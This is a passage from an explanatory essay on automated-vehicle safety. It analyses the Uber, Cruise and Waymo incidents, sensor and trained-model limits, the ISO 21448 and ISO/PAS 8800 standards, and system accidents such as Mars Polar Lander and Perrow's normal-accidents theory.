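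The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the companies' reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two might interfere with each other, and the brake module could not choose between two sets of braking commands. Both are sound engineering reasons, but Uber did not replace everything it had switched off. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the true figures might be worse, but when the British testing centre Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a track with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided it or hit it at a much lower speed.

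Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the company's training prepared operators for it. The scenario was therefore a known one in ISO's scheme. But Uber had not built this knowledge into the part of the software that predicted where pedestrians would go. The NTSB found that Uber had no corporate safety plan and inadequate ways of assessing risk, so the gap was in the organisation as well as the specification.

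Most of the equipment worked as designed. The sensors detected the woman and recorded no failures, the brakes were sound, and the software predicted paths, held back the brakes and sounded the alert as intended. But the classifier did not recognise her, which is a performance insufficiency of trained perception, and the operator did not follow the instructions she had been given. The NTSB is not quite consistent about the classifier, since in one passage it links the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk, and in another it describes a system that could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing there. A better specification would have required the software to consider that a person may cross anywhere, to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as possible even when it is too late to avoid a collision.

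Uber made all of these changes before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, and it now left the Volvo braking on. It had planned some of the system changes before the crash. When Uber ran the recorded data through its newer software, the simulated car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were then limited to 25 mph (40 km/h). At 45 mph, the speed limit in Tempe, a car needs to react to objects much further away, and Uber could well have faced the same conflict again between braking too readily and braking too late.

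Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, look beyond the specification and place the causes on three levels: the technical system and its users, the company's management, and the state of Arizona's weak oversight of testing. They argue that the functional insufficiencies and the operator's behaviour were emergent properties that arose partly from the upper two levels. This explains persuasively why nobody caught the problem. But the word "emergent" does not fit the path prediction as well, because a reviewer could have seen from that component's design alone that it did not account for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

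### Pulling over after a collision

Five years after the Tempe crash, in which the car did too little, a driverless car in San Francisco did more than it should have. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

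Pulling over after a minor collision is a safety measure, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause further collisions and block ambulances. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The specified response to a side impact was to pull over, and the steering, motor and brakes carried it out properly.

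The car's misclassification of the collision was a performance insufficiency, but it led to a second injury because the specification let the car move off without first locating the person it had just hit. A human driver who has hit someone and can no longer see her will normally get out and look before moving the car. A better rule would have kept the car still after any collision that might involve a person, until someone had confirmed that the space around and under it was clear. Cruise recalled its fleet the following month and changed the software so that its cars would stay still after similar crashes.

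Even the rule to stay still needs exceptions. A car stopped on a railway crossing needs to move, and a car in the path of a fire may need to as well. Staying still is the better default because driving over a person would do such grave harm, and the car has very little evidence that nobody is there. But either choice carries risk, and the original designers probably also saw their rule as a choice between two risks.

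### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* evidently describes the same event, in San Antonio, where the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars capable of driving without a person.

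The sensing worked at least well enough to detect possible deep water, and the brakes worked too. The fault lay in what the car did with the information. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so the kind of gap can only be inferred. The most obvious reading is that the response was badly chosen, because slowing down helps with a puddle but does little about a flood. But Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests a conflict of goals. A car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind, and software that weighs this danger against an uncertain one ahead could compromise by slowing down. Here that was worse than either stopping or maintaining speed, because the car neither stayed out of the water nor kept up with the traffic.

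A better specification would forbid the car to enter standing water unless it had good evidence that the water was shallow enough, and would define how it should stop or turn round safely on a fast road. But if the car stopped for every wet patch that might be deep, it would brake needlessly in front of other drivers whenever it rained. Someone has to decide how deep is too deep and how sure the car must be. Cameras and lidar also do not easily measure the depth of muddy water.

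Waymo did not have such a rule ready. On the day of the incident, it used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would avoid fast roads likely to flood. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

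Nine days later, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road during storms in Atlanta and got stuck. Transport Topics reported that the company then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that San Antonio had been closed since April. An operating restriction is also a specification, and it can miss cases too. The Atlanta road was either a slow one, which the restriction did not cover, or a fast one where Waymo had probably not identified the risk of flooding in time.

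### Would better requirements solve the problem?

The missing requirement was easy to write after each of these accidents, so one could argue that engineers need only write better requirements beforehand. The Tempe crash supports this argument. Uber's operators knew about mid-block crossings, the company could change the software within months, and the changed software would apparently have prevented the death. The open context does not excuse a gap that people already know about.

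Salem and colleagues have developed the reply into a method. They note that ISO 21448 gives guidance on identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for dealing with gaps in the specification. Their Risk Management Core starts from a catalogue of scenarios, knowledge of what can cause harm, and a limit on acceptable risk. Engineers first write the target behaviour as facts and if-then rules. Let *T* be the set of behaviours the rules require and *H* the set of hazardous behaviours. The method then proceeds in two rounds.

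In the first round, engineers look for behaviour in both sets, *T* ∩ *H*, where the car does as it was told and endangers someone. They estimate the risk, compare it with the limit and, if it is too high, set a safety goal, add requirements to meet it and check again. If a requirement proves infeasible, they can restrict the operating conditions instead. The second round deals with hazardous departures from the target behaviour, *H* \ *T*, such as a failure to recognise a pedestrian. The car passes when the two risks together are below the limit:

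risk(*T* ∩ *H*) + risk(*H* \ *T*) < acceptable risk.

In the Tempe crash, the missing goal for pedestrians belongs to the first round and the misclassification to the second.

Their worked example happens to resemble the Tempe crash. A car approaching a crosswalk at a T-junction must assume that any pedestrian near the crosswalk intends to use it, and stop. This is safe in the original scenario. In a variation, the pedestrian crosses between the car and the crosswalk, too far from the crosswalk to count as near it. No rule requires the car to stop, so it keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian while following its specification exactly.

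To illustrate a risk assessment, Salem and colleagues imagine 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, each driving 22 hours a day. They assume that each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks per year, and that one in 3,000 of these is fatal. That makes one death a year in about 8 million hours of driving, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Berlin's human drivers had one recorded pedestrian death at a crosswalk in six years, at about 359 million hours of driving a year, or 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. (The paper prints Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million kilometres, but the result requires 8.623 billion.) The vans' death rate is about 270 times higher, so the specification has to change.

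Salem and colleagues offer the figure of 270 only to illustrate the procedure. They acknowledge that it has no value as a finding, because the near misses are invented and the human rate is based on only one death. The calculation shows how a team can decide whether a gap matters enough to close, which is more useful than telling the team to make the specification complete.

Their remedy is to infer the pedestrian's intention from the whole traffic situation instead of from position alone. Under their new requirement, if the car detects a crosswalk, it must reliably detect pedestrians' intention to cross there. This closes the gap in the example, but the requirement applies only once the car has detected a crosswalk, and the woman in Tempe was more than 100 metres from the nearest one. Requiring reliable detection also leaves much of the problem to the perception software.

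None of this makes it a bad method. If the catalogue included a scenario like Tempe, a second pass would presumably lead to a rule for people who cross far from any crosswalk, but someone has to add that scenario first. Salem and colleagues take the catalogue as given and leave its omissions outside their scope. They write that after the change, the hazardous event would no longer occur in their catalogue "of two scenarios". They also accept that nobody can prove a system avoids every hazardous event in an open environment, so they measure the remaining risk instead of aiming for none.

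Waymo's experience on freeways gives some idea of how hard this is. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, the company changed its software to recognise freeway construction zones better, slow down in them and give them a more suitable priority over other freeway hazards. This was a better requirement in the sense the reply meant, because it corrected a conflict of goals. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June 2026, but the change had not fully solved the problem. Rivers reports that its cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, though nobody was hurt. Without the number of miles driven before and after the change, we cannot conclude that the new software was no better than the old, and faulty recognition may have caused some of the incidents.

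A system with an incomplete specification can still have a good safety record, because a low average crash rate over all driving can include a few situations that the car handles badly every time. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers mentions alongside the closed lanes. California's authorities judged the freeway problem by the danger to construction workers and barred the cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo's new recalls followed within days. The immediate remedy for the closed lanes was to keep the whole fleet off freeways, so the engineers do not yet have to specify what a car should do when it finds a lane closed.

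## Limits of sensors and trained models

A rule about closed lanes is useful only if the car can tell that a lane is closed. Sensors collect data, fusion software combines data from different sensors, detectors find objects, and a tracker follows each object over time. Technical limits, or performance insufficiencies, at any of these stages can make the car's information about the road inaccurate. Some of these stages are usually trained models, programs that developers produce from examples instead of written rules.

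### What weather, light and distance do to sensors

A camera records light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and radar does the same with radio waves. The three sensors therefore have different weaknesses.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog, snow | Contrast falls, and drops on the lens or windscreen hide part of the view | Fewer pulses return from distant objects, and droplets near the car create false points | Least affected, though heavy rain weakens the signal |
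| Low sun | Glare can wash out the image | Sunlight adds noise and false points | Almost no effect |
| Darkness | Unlit objects may disappear | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Distance | An object covers fewer pixels | An object returns fewer points | Neighbouring objects merge into one |
| Occlusion | Hidden objects are invisible | Hidden objects are invisible | Mostly the same, apart from occasional reflections |

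To imitate the loss of lidar points in bad weather, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a simple formula. A point at distance *d* survives with probability

*P*(*d*) = e^(−α*d*),

where α is larger in worse weather. If α is 0.01 per metre, a value chosen here for illustration, 82% of points survive at 20 metres and 37% at 100 metres. Distance thins the points even in clear air, because the laser beams spread apart. An object five times as far away catches about one twenty-fifth as many beams. The two effects multiply, so a car at 100 metres returns about 56 times fewer points than the same car at 20 metres.

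Occlusion is a different kind of limit, because a better sensor in the same place would not remove it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles 12 metres ahead. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in 10 metres from 30 km/h. From 50 km/h it needs 23 metres and would hit the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. Designers can require the car to slow down wherever a parked vehicle might hide someone.

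### Combining sensors and following objects

Combining sensors makes sense because radar copes well with fog and cameras can read signs, but the sensors sometimes disagree. If the fusion software accepts an object that any one sensor reports, the vehicle misses fewer real objects but brakes for more false ones. Requiring the sensors to agree has the opposite effect. Bad weather makes disagreements between sensors more common. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions based on camera, lidar and radar data from real bad weather, starts from the observation that fog, rain, snow and low light make the sensors both unreliable and inconsistent with one another.

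Fusion also depends on timing. If a car approaches at 30 metres per second and the lidar data arrive a tenth of a second late, the lidar places it 3 metres from where the camera does. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured the effect of such delays by introducing them as deliberate attacks. A lidar delay of one frame cut a standard score for object detection by up to 88.5%. A tracking program was more sensitive to camera delays, and a delay of three frames cut its accuracy score by 73%. Because the delays were introduced on purpose, these figures show how sensitive the software is to bad timing, but not how often bad timing occurs.

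A tracker can reduce the effect of missed detections because it keeps an object in its record for a while after the detector stops reporting it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) considers a car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the assumed speed of 40 km/h and rate of ten frames per second, the fourteen misses take 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 metres.

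In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated perception errors by how much they would affect the car's motion. For an object that does not exist, the rating is the speed the car would lose by braking for it. For a missed object, it is the hardest braking or sharpest swerve needed to avoid it. In two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the researchers had chosen. A detector's total number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Kaul and colleagues present their ratings as a way to pick out errors worth studying, and warn against using them in place of tests in which the software drives.

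### Misses that come in runs

A detector that misses an object in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next, because whatever made the object hard to see is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than they would be if each miss were independent. Under independence, a detector that misses an object in 10% of frames would miss it fourteen times in a row with a probability of 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion.

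*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) therefore modelled an object's visibility to the detector as a Markov chain, in which the state at each step depends on the state just before. A simplified version shows how much this matters. Keep the overall miss rate at 10%, but let the chance of a miss be 90% whenever the previous frame was also a miss. The probability that fourteen given frames are all misses is then

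0.1 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.025,

or about one in 40. A test that only counts missed frames would give this detector the same score as one with independent misses.

The cause of errors affects how strongly they depend on each other. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider a car waiting to turn left that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position in several successive frames. If rain is interfering with the sensor, they think engineers can treat the errors as independent. If the cause is how the oncoming vehicle's surface reflects light, the problem will recur in every frame. The assumption about rain seems reasonable for falling drops, but not for a drop on the lens.

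Engineers sometimes assume independence anyway because it makes the arithmetic manageable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a camera system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi at an airport. The system examines twelve images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. The probability of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is

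Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is four times better than the target.

Now suppose that 1% of signs are hard to see, perhaps because the sun is behind them, and that the detector misses these in 95% of images. If it misses other signs in about 9% of images, its average miss rate is still 10%. But nearly every hard sign will go unconfirmed, so the system fails on about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target rate.

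The paper acknowledges that successive images are not independent. It defends assuming independence when setting requirements, but says that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent images. This approach is reasonable as long as nobody treats the 10% limit as sufficient. The detector with the hard signs meets that limit and still misses the target by a wide margin, so the decisive test has to count signs instead of images. The size of the test should also be measured in signs, because the paper calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the error rate closely enough, and a thousand images of one sign provide far fewer than a thousand independent samples.

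Treating every missed frame as a crash overstates the risk. Salvi and colleagues do this deliberately, to be cautious, when they estimate the risk from a widely used object detector. Their upper limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames per second. The true rate is probably below this limit, but the limit is too high to help anyone decide whether the detector is good enough.

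### What a test score leaves open

To train a detector, developers collect images and label them, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes them gradually to reduce the network's errors on these images. The developers then measure its error rate on images they kept out of training.

Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, without writing down what a pedestrian looks like. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, discuss the definition of an AI model in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 guidance on AI in road vehicles. They find it useful because it identifies this property, that the model makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A classical specification for a brake controller can state a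 rule for every pedal pressure, including pressures nobody has tried. Labelled images are individual cases and don't specify what the network should do with an image unlike any of them, so developers have no rule against which to check its answer.

The test score does not settle this either. It is an average,

error rate = Σ *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the share of the test images taken in condition *x* and *e*(*x*) is the error rate in that condition. Suppose a detector makes errors in 1% of daytime images and 20% of images from rainy nights. If 5% of the test images come from rainy nights, the overall error rate is just under 2%. In a place where rainy nights make up 40% of driving, the same detector has an error rate of 8.6%. Engineers call such a change in the mix of inputs distribution shift. If the developers collected no images from rainy nights at all, they have a data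 gap. The score is then 1%, and nothing about it hints at the 20%. Developers can fill gaps they know about, but rare conditions take a great deal of driving to find and measure.

A subtler problem is underspecification, in which the training data allow several solutions that perform equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere. One network might recognise vehicles largely by their wheels and the shadow underneath, and another by their large, flat, rectangular backs. Both could score 99% on ordinary traffic images, but the second would be much more likely to mistake a large rectangular road sign on a bend for a vehicle.

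In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their accuracy differed noticeably more on images altered by, for example, blurring or pixelation. In a medical example, the models differed on eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A good score therefore applies only to the trained model and the kind of data that were tested, and repeating the same training can produce a model with different weaknesses.

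### Experiments under degraded conditions

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested how well scores from recorded data predict what a car does on the road. They fitted a Volkswagen Passat with two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives, that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used lidar, with separate software for detecting objects and planning a path. They also wrote or adapted programs for 72 disturbances, such as fog, blur, glare and missing lidar points, at several strengths.

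The researchers first applied the disturbances to recorded data and measured how far the steering commands changed or how many detections remained. They then checked which disturbances the car's computer could produce fast enough, and added those to the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings.

Results on recordings only weakly predicted results on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. None of the five worst cases in the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. One kind of random noise left at least 90% of lidar detections intact at every strength, but on the road it led to a collision after a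 tenth of the route. A disturbance that thinned out the lidar points removed about a quarter of detections on average, but the car still completed the route even at the strongest setting.

Consecutive missed detections may explain part of this. In the successful lidar drives, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres, but Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear from frame to frame. They suspect that this flickering kept the planning software from settling on a stable path. Errors can also build up in driving tests, unlike in recordings, because a small steering error moves the car and the next image then shows the road from a slightly wrong position.

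In a final experiment, they trained the camera network further on a mix of the original images and artificially disturbed copies. They then drove both versions three times each in real conditions. The table gives the number of completed drives.

| Condition | Original network | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
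| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In normal conditions, both networks completed every drive, so a pass-or-fail test on a cloudy day would not have distinguished them. In sun glare, all three drives with the original network ended in collisions, two of them within the first 14% of the route. The improvement is impressive because the artificial disturbances were crude and did not closely resemble real mud or glare. However, the researchers trained and tested the networks on the same 450-metre street and ran only three test drives per condition, so the results do not show that the improved network would handle mud on a different street.

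Planning software also performs worse in bad weather. *GraphWorld* (2026) introduces a planning network of the same name and tests it on recorded drives with simulated snow, rain and fog. The network's average collision rate, measured by comparing its planned paths with the recorded traffic, about doubled, from 0.08 on clean data to 0.16 or 0.17. A rival planner, SparseDrive, had rates between 0.30 and 0.36 in the same simulated weather. This test has the same weakness as the Passat recordings, because the software did not control a car.

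Rare behavior by other drivers can also cause distribution shift, even when the weather and the sensors stay the same. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two well-known end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, among vehicles programmed to create dangerous situations. Both networks handled steady traffic well but performed notably worse in the hostile traffic.

### Waymo and the construction zones

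Construction zones are difficult for many of these reasons. They change from day to day, no two look alike, and only a few cones may separate an open lane from a closed one. Waymo's recall 26E035 followed six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. According to the company's report to NHTSA, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs, drove past them and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

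Despite these measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed adjacent lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had identified and dealt with the root causes. The company's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June.

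Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The wrong priority is most naturally classed as a specification insufficiency, and the failed recognition is a performance insufficiency. Waymo's wording does not specify which cause applied to which car, and the two may have combined. If the software assigned only a moderate probability to the lane being closed, a more certain danger in its own lane could have led it to steer towards the cones.

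Work zones are hard to recognise from camera images. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system that uses such images to judge when a car enters a work zone. Its timing was off by an average of 4.7 seconds, or about 137 metres at 105 km/h. Some of the error comes from the task itself, because people labelling the videos do not always agree on where a work zone begins.

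The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for a weakness in shared software.

When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating protocols. Its amended report of 2 July adds that the new software improves recognition, priorities and speed in construction zones, as well as the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. If a car enters one anyway, Waymo now makes more use of remote assistance, in which staff advise the car from a distance. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

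### Does AI need its own safety analysis?

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance specific to trained models. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, then use these to set requirements for the training data, such as which conditions the images must include. They test the model both alone and as part of the larger system, then monitor it in use. The guidance treats a dataset almost as a component, with its own design, safety analysis and maintenance. This suits the way trained models fail, since omitting a kind of image from the training data can matter as much as omitting a line from a specification.

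Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that developers apply such analysis to too few components. They object to the habit of exempting AI components labelled QM, the lowest rating under ISO 26262.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, and the total of 6 gives QM. They add that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. ISO 21448, however, requires a closer look at the risk whenever severity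 and controllability are both above zero.

A QM rating does not rule out a hazard that arises without a malfunction, since the rating concerns only malfunctions. But the example of a system confusing two parallel roads does not show that the risk is too high, because this is assumed so that the method can continue. The example also does not depend much on AI. A conventional program that matched satellite positions to a map could make the same mistake, and ISO 21448 would apply to it too.

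The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive also show how hard it is to turn a hazard into a target for a model. The software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is inside its operational design domain, and it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Elsewhere they specify five judgements per second, which is 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of those to be wrong. The two limits can be reconciled only if a long run of wrong judgements counts as one false classification, but the requirement does not include that rule. They offer the list as a proof of concept, but a real specification would have to define how false classifications are counted.

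Nolte and colleagues think people often draw too sharp a line between AI and other software. In their account, some risks come from the open road and affect any automated car, however its software works. Others come from trained models: gaps in datasets, outputs that can change sharply after a slight change in the input, and networks too complex for engineers to inspect as they would a conventional design.

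Nolte and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles. If the designers forgot that parked vehicles can hide people, the car may pass parked vehicles too fast, whether its software is a neural network or a set of written rules. The first analysis can therefore establish how the car must behave without considering the technology. If the designers then choose a trained model, the same finding leads to an AI-specific requirement, such as that the training images include labelled hidden areas. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this first analysis already exists and gives little help in connecting it to the model's requirements.

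This order of work seems better, and the experiment with the Passat supports it. The lidar system used fixed geometric rules, with no training, to group nearby points into objects, and it still collided when the data deteriorated. An analysis limited to AI would have left this system out. Underspecification is the objection to going further and treating a trained model like any other software. Engineers can read the grouping rules and predict how they will handle sparse points, but they cannot do that with a network.

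In the construction-zone recall, the hazard was driving into a closed lane at speed. Analysts can identify that hazard without knowing how the software works, but the repair depends on the cause. If a written rule sets the wrong priority, programmers can change the rule and trace its effects. If a trained model does not recognise the closure, developers need new examples and further training, which may also change how the model responds to things it used to recognise. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into operation.

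## Sound parts that cause a hazard together

A new version of a program can do its own job better than the old one and still make a car more dangerous, because other programs use its output. Engineers may test each program thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the danger appears only when the programs run together.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, distinguishes system accidents from component failure accidents, around which safety engineering developed, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. A component failure accident occurs when one or more parts break or stop meeting their specification, while a system accident results from interactions among parts, which may be mechanical, digital or human. Leveson has also called system accidents component-interaction accidents, a more descriptive term. She suggests that they once received less attention because engineers could test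 every interaction in a simple machine and design out the bad ones. Software has made this much harder because it lets designers connect many more parts.

### Two landings

One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft that NASA lost on 3 December 1999 as it descended to Mars. The lander sent no data on the way down, so the investigators could identify only the most probable cause.

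The lander had three legs, each with a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor give a false signal for a few hundredths of a second. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and stored a touchdown signal if two readings in a row agreed. It began to act on this information only at a height of 40 metres, but by then the false signal was already in its memory, so it shut down the engines at once. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and under Martian gravity it would have hit the ground at

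√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

or 78 km/h, about nine times the planned speed.

Nothing in this sequence had to malfunction. Sensors of this type often respond to a jolt, and the legs unfolded as they should. The programmers worked from written requirements that did not describe the false signals, although other engineers on the project knew about them. A test of the landing sequence could have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the test with the right wiring. Leveson attributes errors of this kind to the design of the whole system, including how designers divide its functions among the components.

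Lufthansa flight 2904 had the opposite problem: its software registered the landing too late. The Airbus A320, with 70 people aboard, landed in heavy rain at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Airliners slow down on the runway with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Spoilers or reverse thrust can cause a crash if they come on fully in flight, so the A320's software blocked both until it detected a landing. It allowed the spoilers only if each of the two main landing gear legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). It allowed reverse thrust only if both legs carried that load.

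The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and tilted the aircraft into the wind, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The right leg touched first, and the left followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later. Meanwhile, the right wheels slid on a film of water and turned too slowly to meet the other condition. By the time the left leg touched down and the software released the spoilers and reverse thrust, less than half of the runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also listed design features that had limited the braking.

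Making such logic stricter or looser only replaces one danger with another. Requiring more evidence of a landing might have saved Mars Polar Lander, but it would have delayed the airliner's braking further. Accepting a load on one leg would have helped the airliner, but an aircraft that bounces can also have weight on one leg just before it goes back into the air.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would keep having accidents whatever their designers did. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) traces his theory to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow described systems by two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned ways that people cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that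 parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the others.

Both properties contributed to an accident at a chemical plant in England that Leveson uses as an example. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, when the computer had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It froze the settings as specified, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve released the contents into the air. This is an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity, since hardly anyone would expect the oil level in a gearbox to affect the cooling of a reactor. The coupling was tight because, once the catalyst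 was in, the reactor heated up faster than people could work out what was happening.

Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He argued that people should not build these systems if the accidents would be catastrophic, because every attempt to make such a system safer adds complexity and so makes accidents more likely. He was thinking mainly of small failures that combine, but Dulac and colleagues point out that parts can also interact dangerously when none of them has failed.

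Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow's argument works only if redundancy is the sole remedy. They agree with him that redundancy and added safety devices can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core, which partly melted. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control system. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the program that managed the redundancy, not from the much simpler control software.

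Designers have other options, though, many of which make a system simpler. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, fit an interlock that blocks a dangerous action, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace, with strict rules for handing aircraft over to the next, and aircraft stay far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake in time. Designers can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

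This is a good answer to Perrow's point about redundancy, but it does not answer his whole claim. Loosening the coupling takes a system out of the group he was describing, so it does not prove that systems in that group can be safe. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that tightly coupled systems can run with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues use similar reasoning to object that neither system is tightly coupled. They also accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system.

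The remaining disagreement is about how often a simpler, looser design can do the same job. Dulac and colleagues think it usually can, with some loss of functions or efficiency. For the English reactor, exempting the cooling water from the instruction to freeze the settings would probably have been enough.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American school buses carry a stop sign on a hinged arm. When the bus driver extends the arm and turns on flashing red lights, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped while children get on or off, because some may cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on too early.

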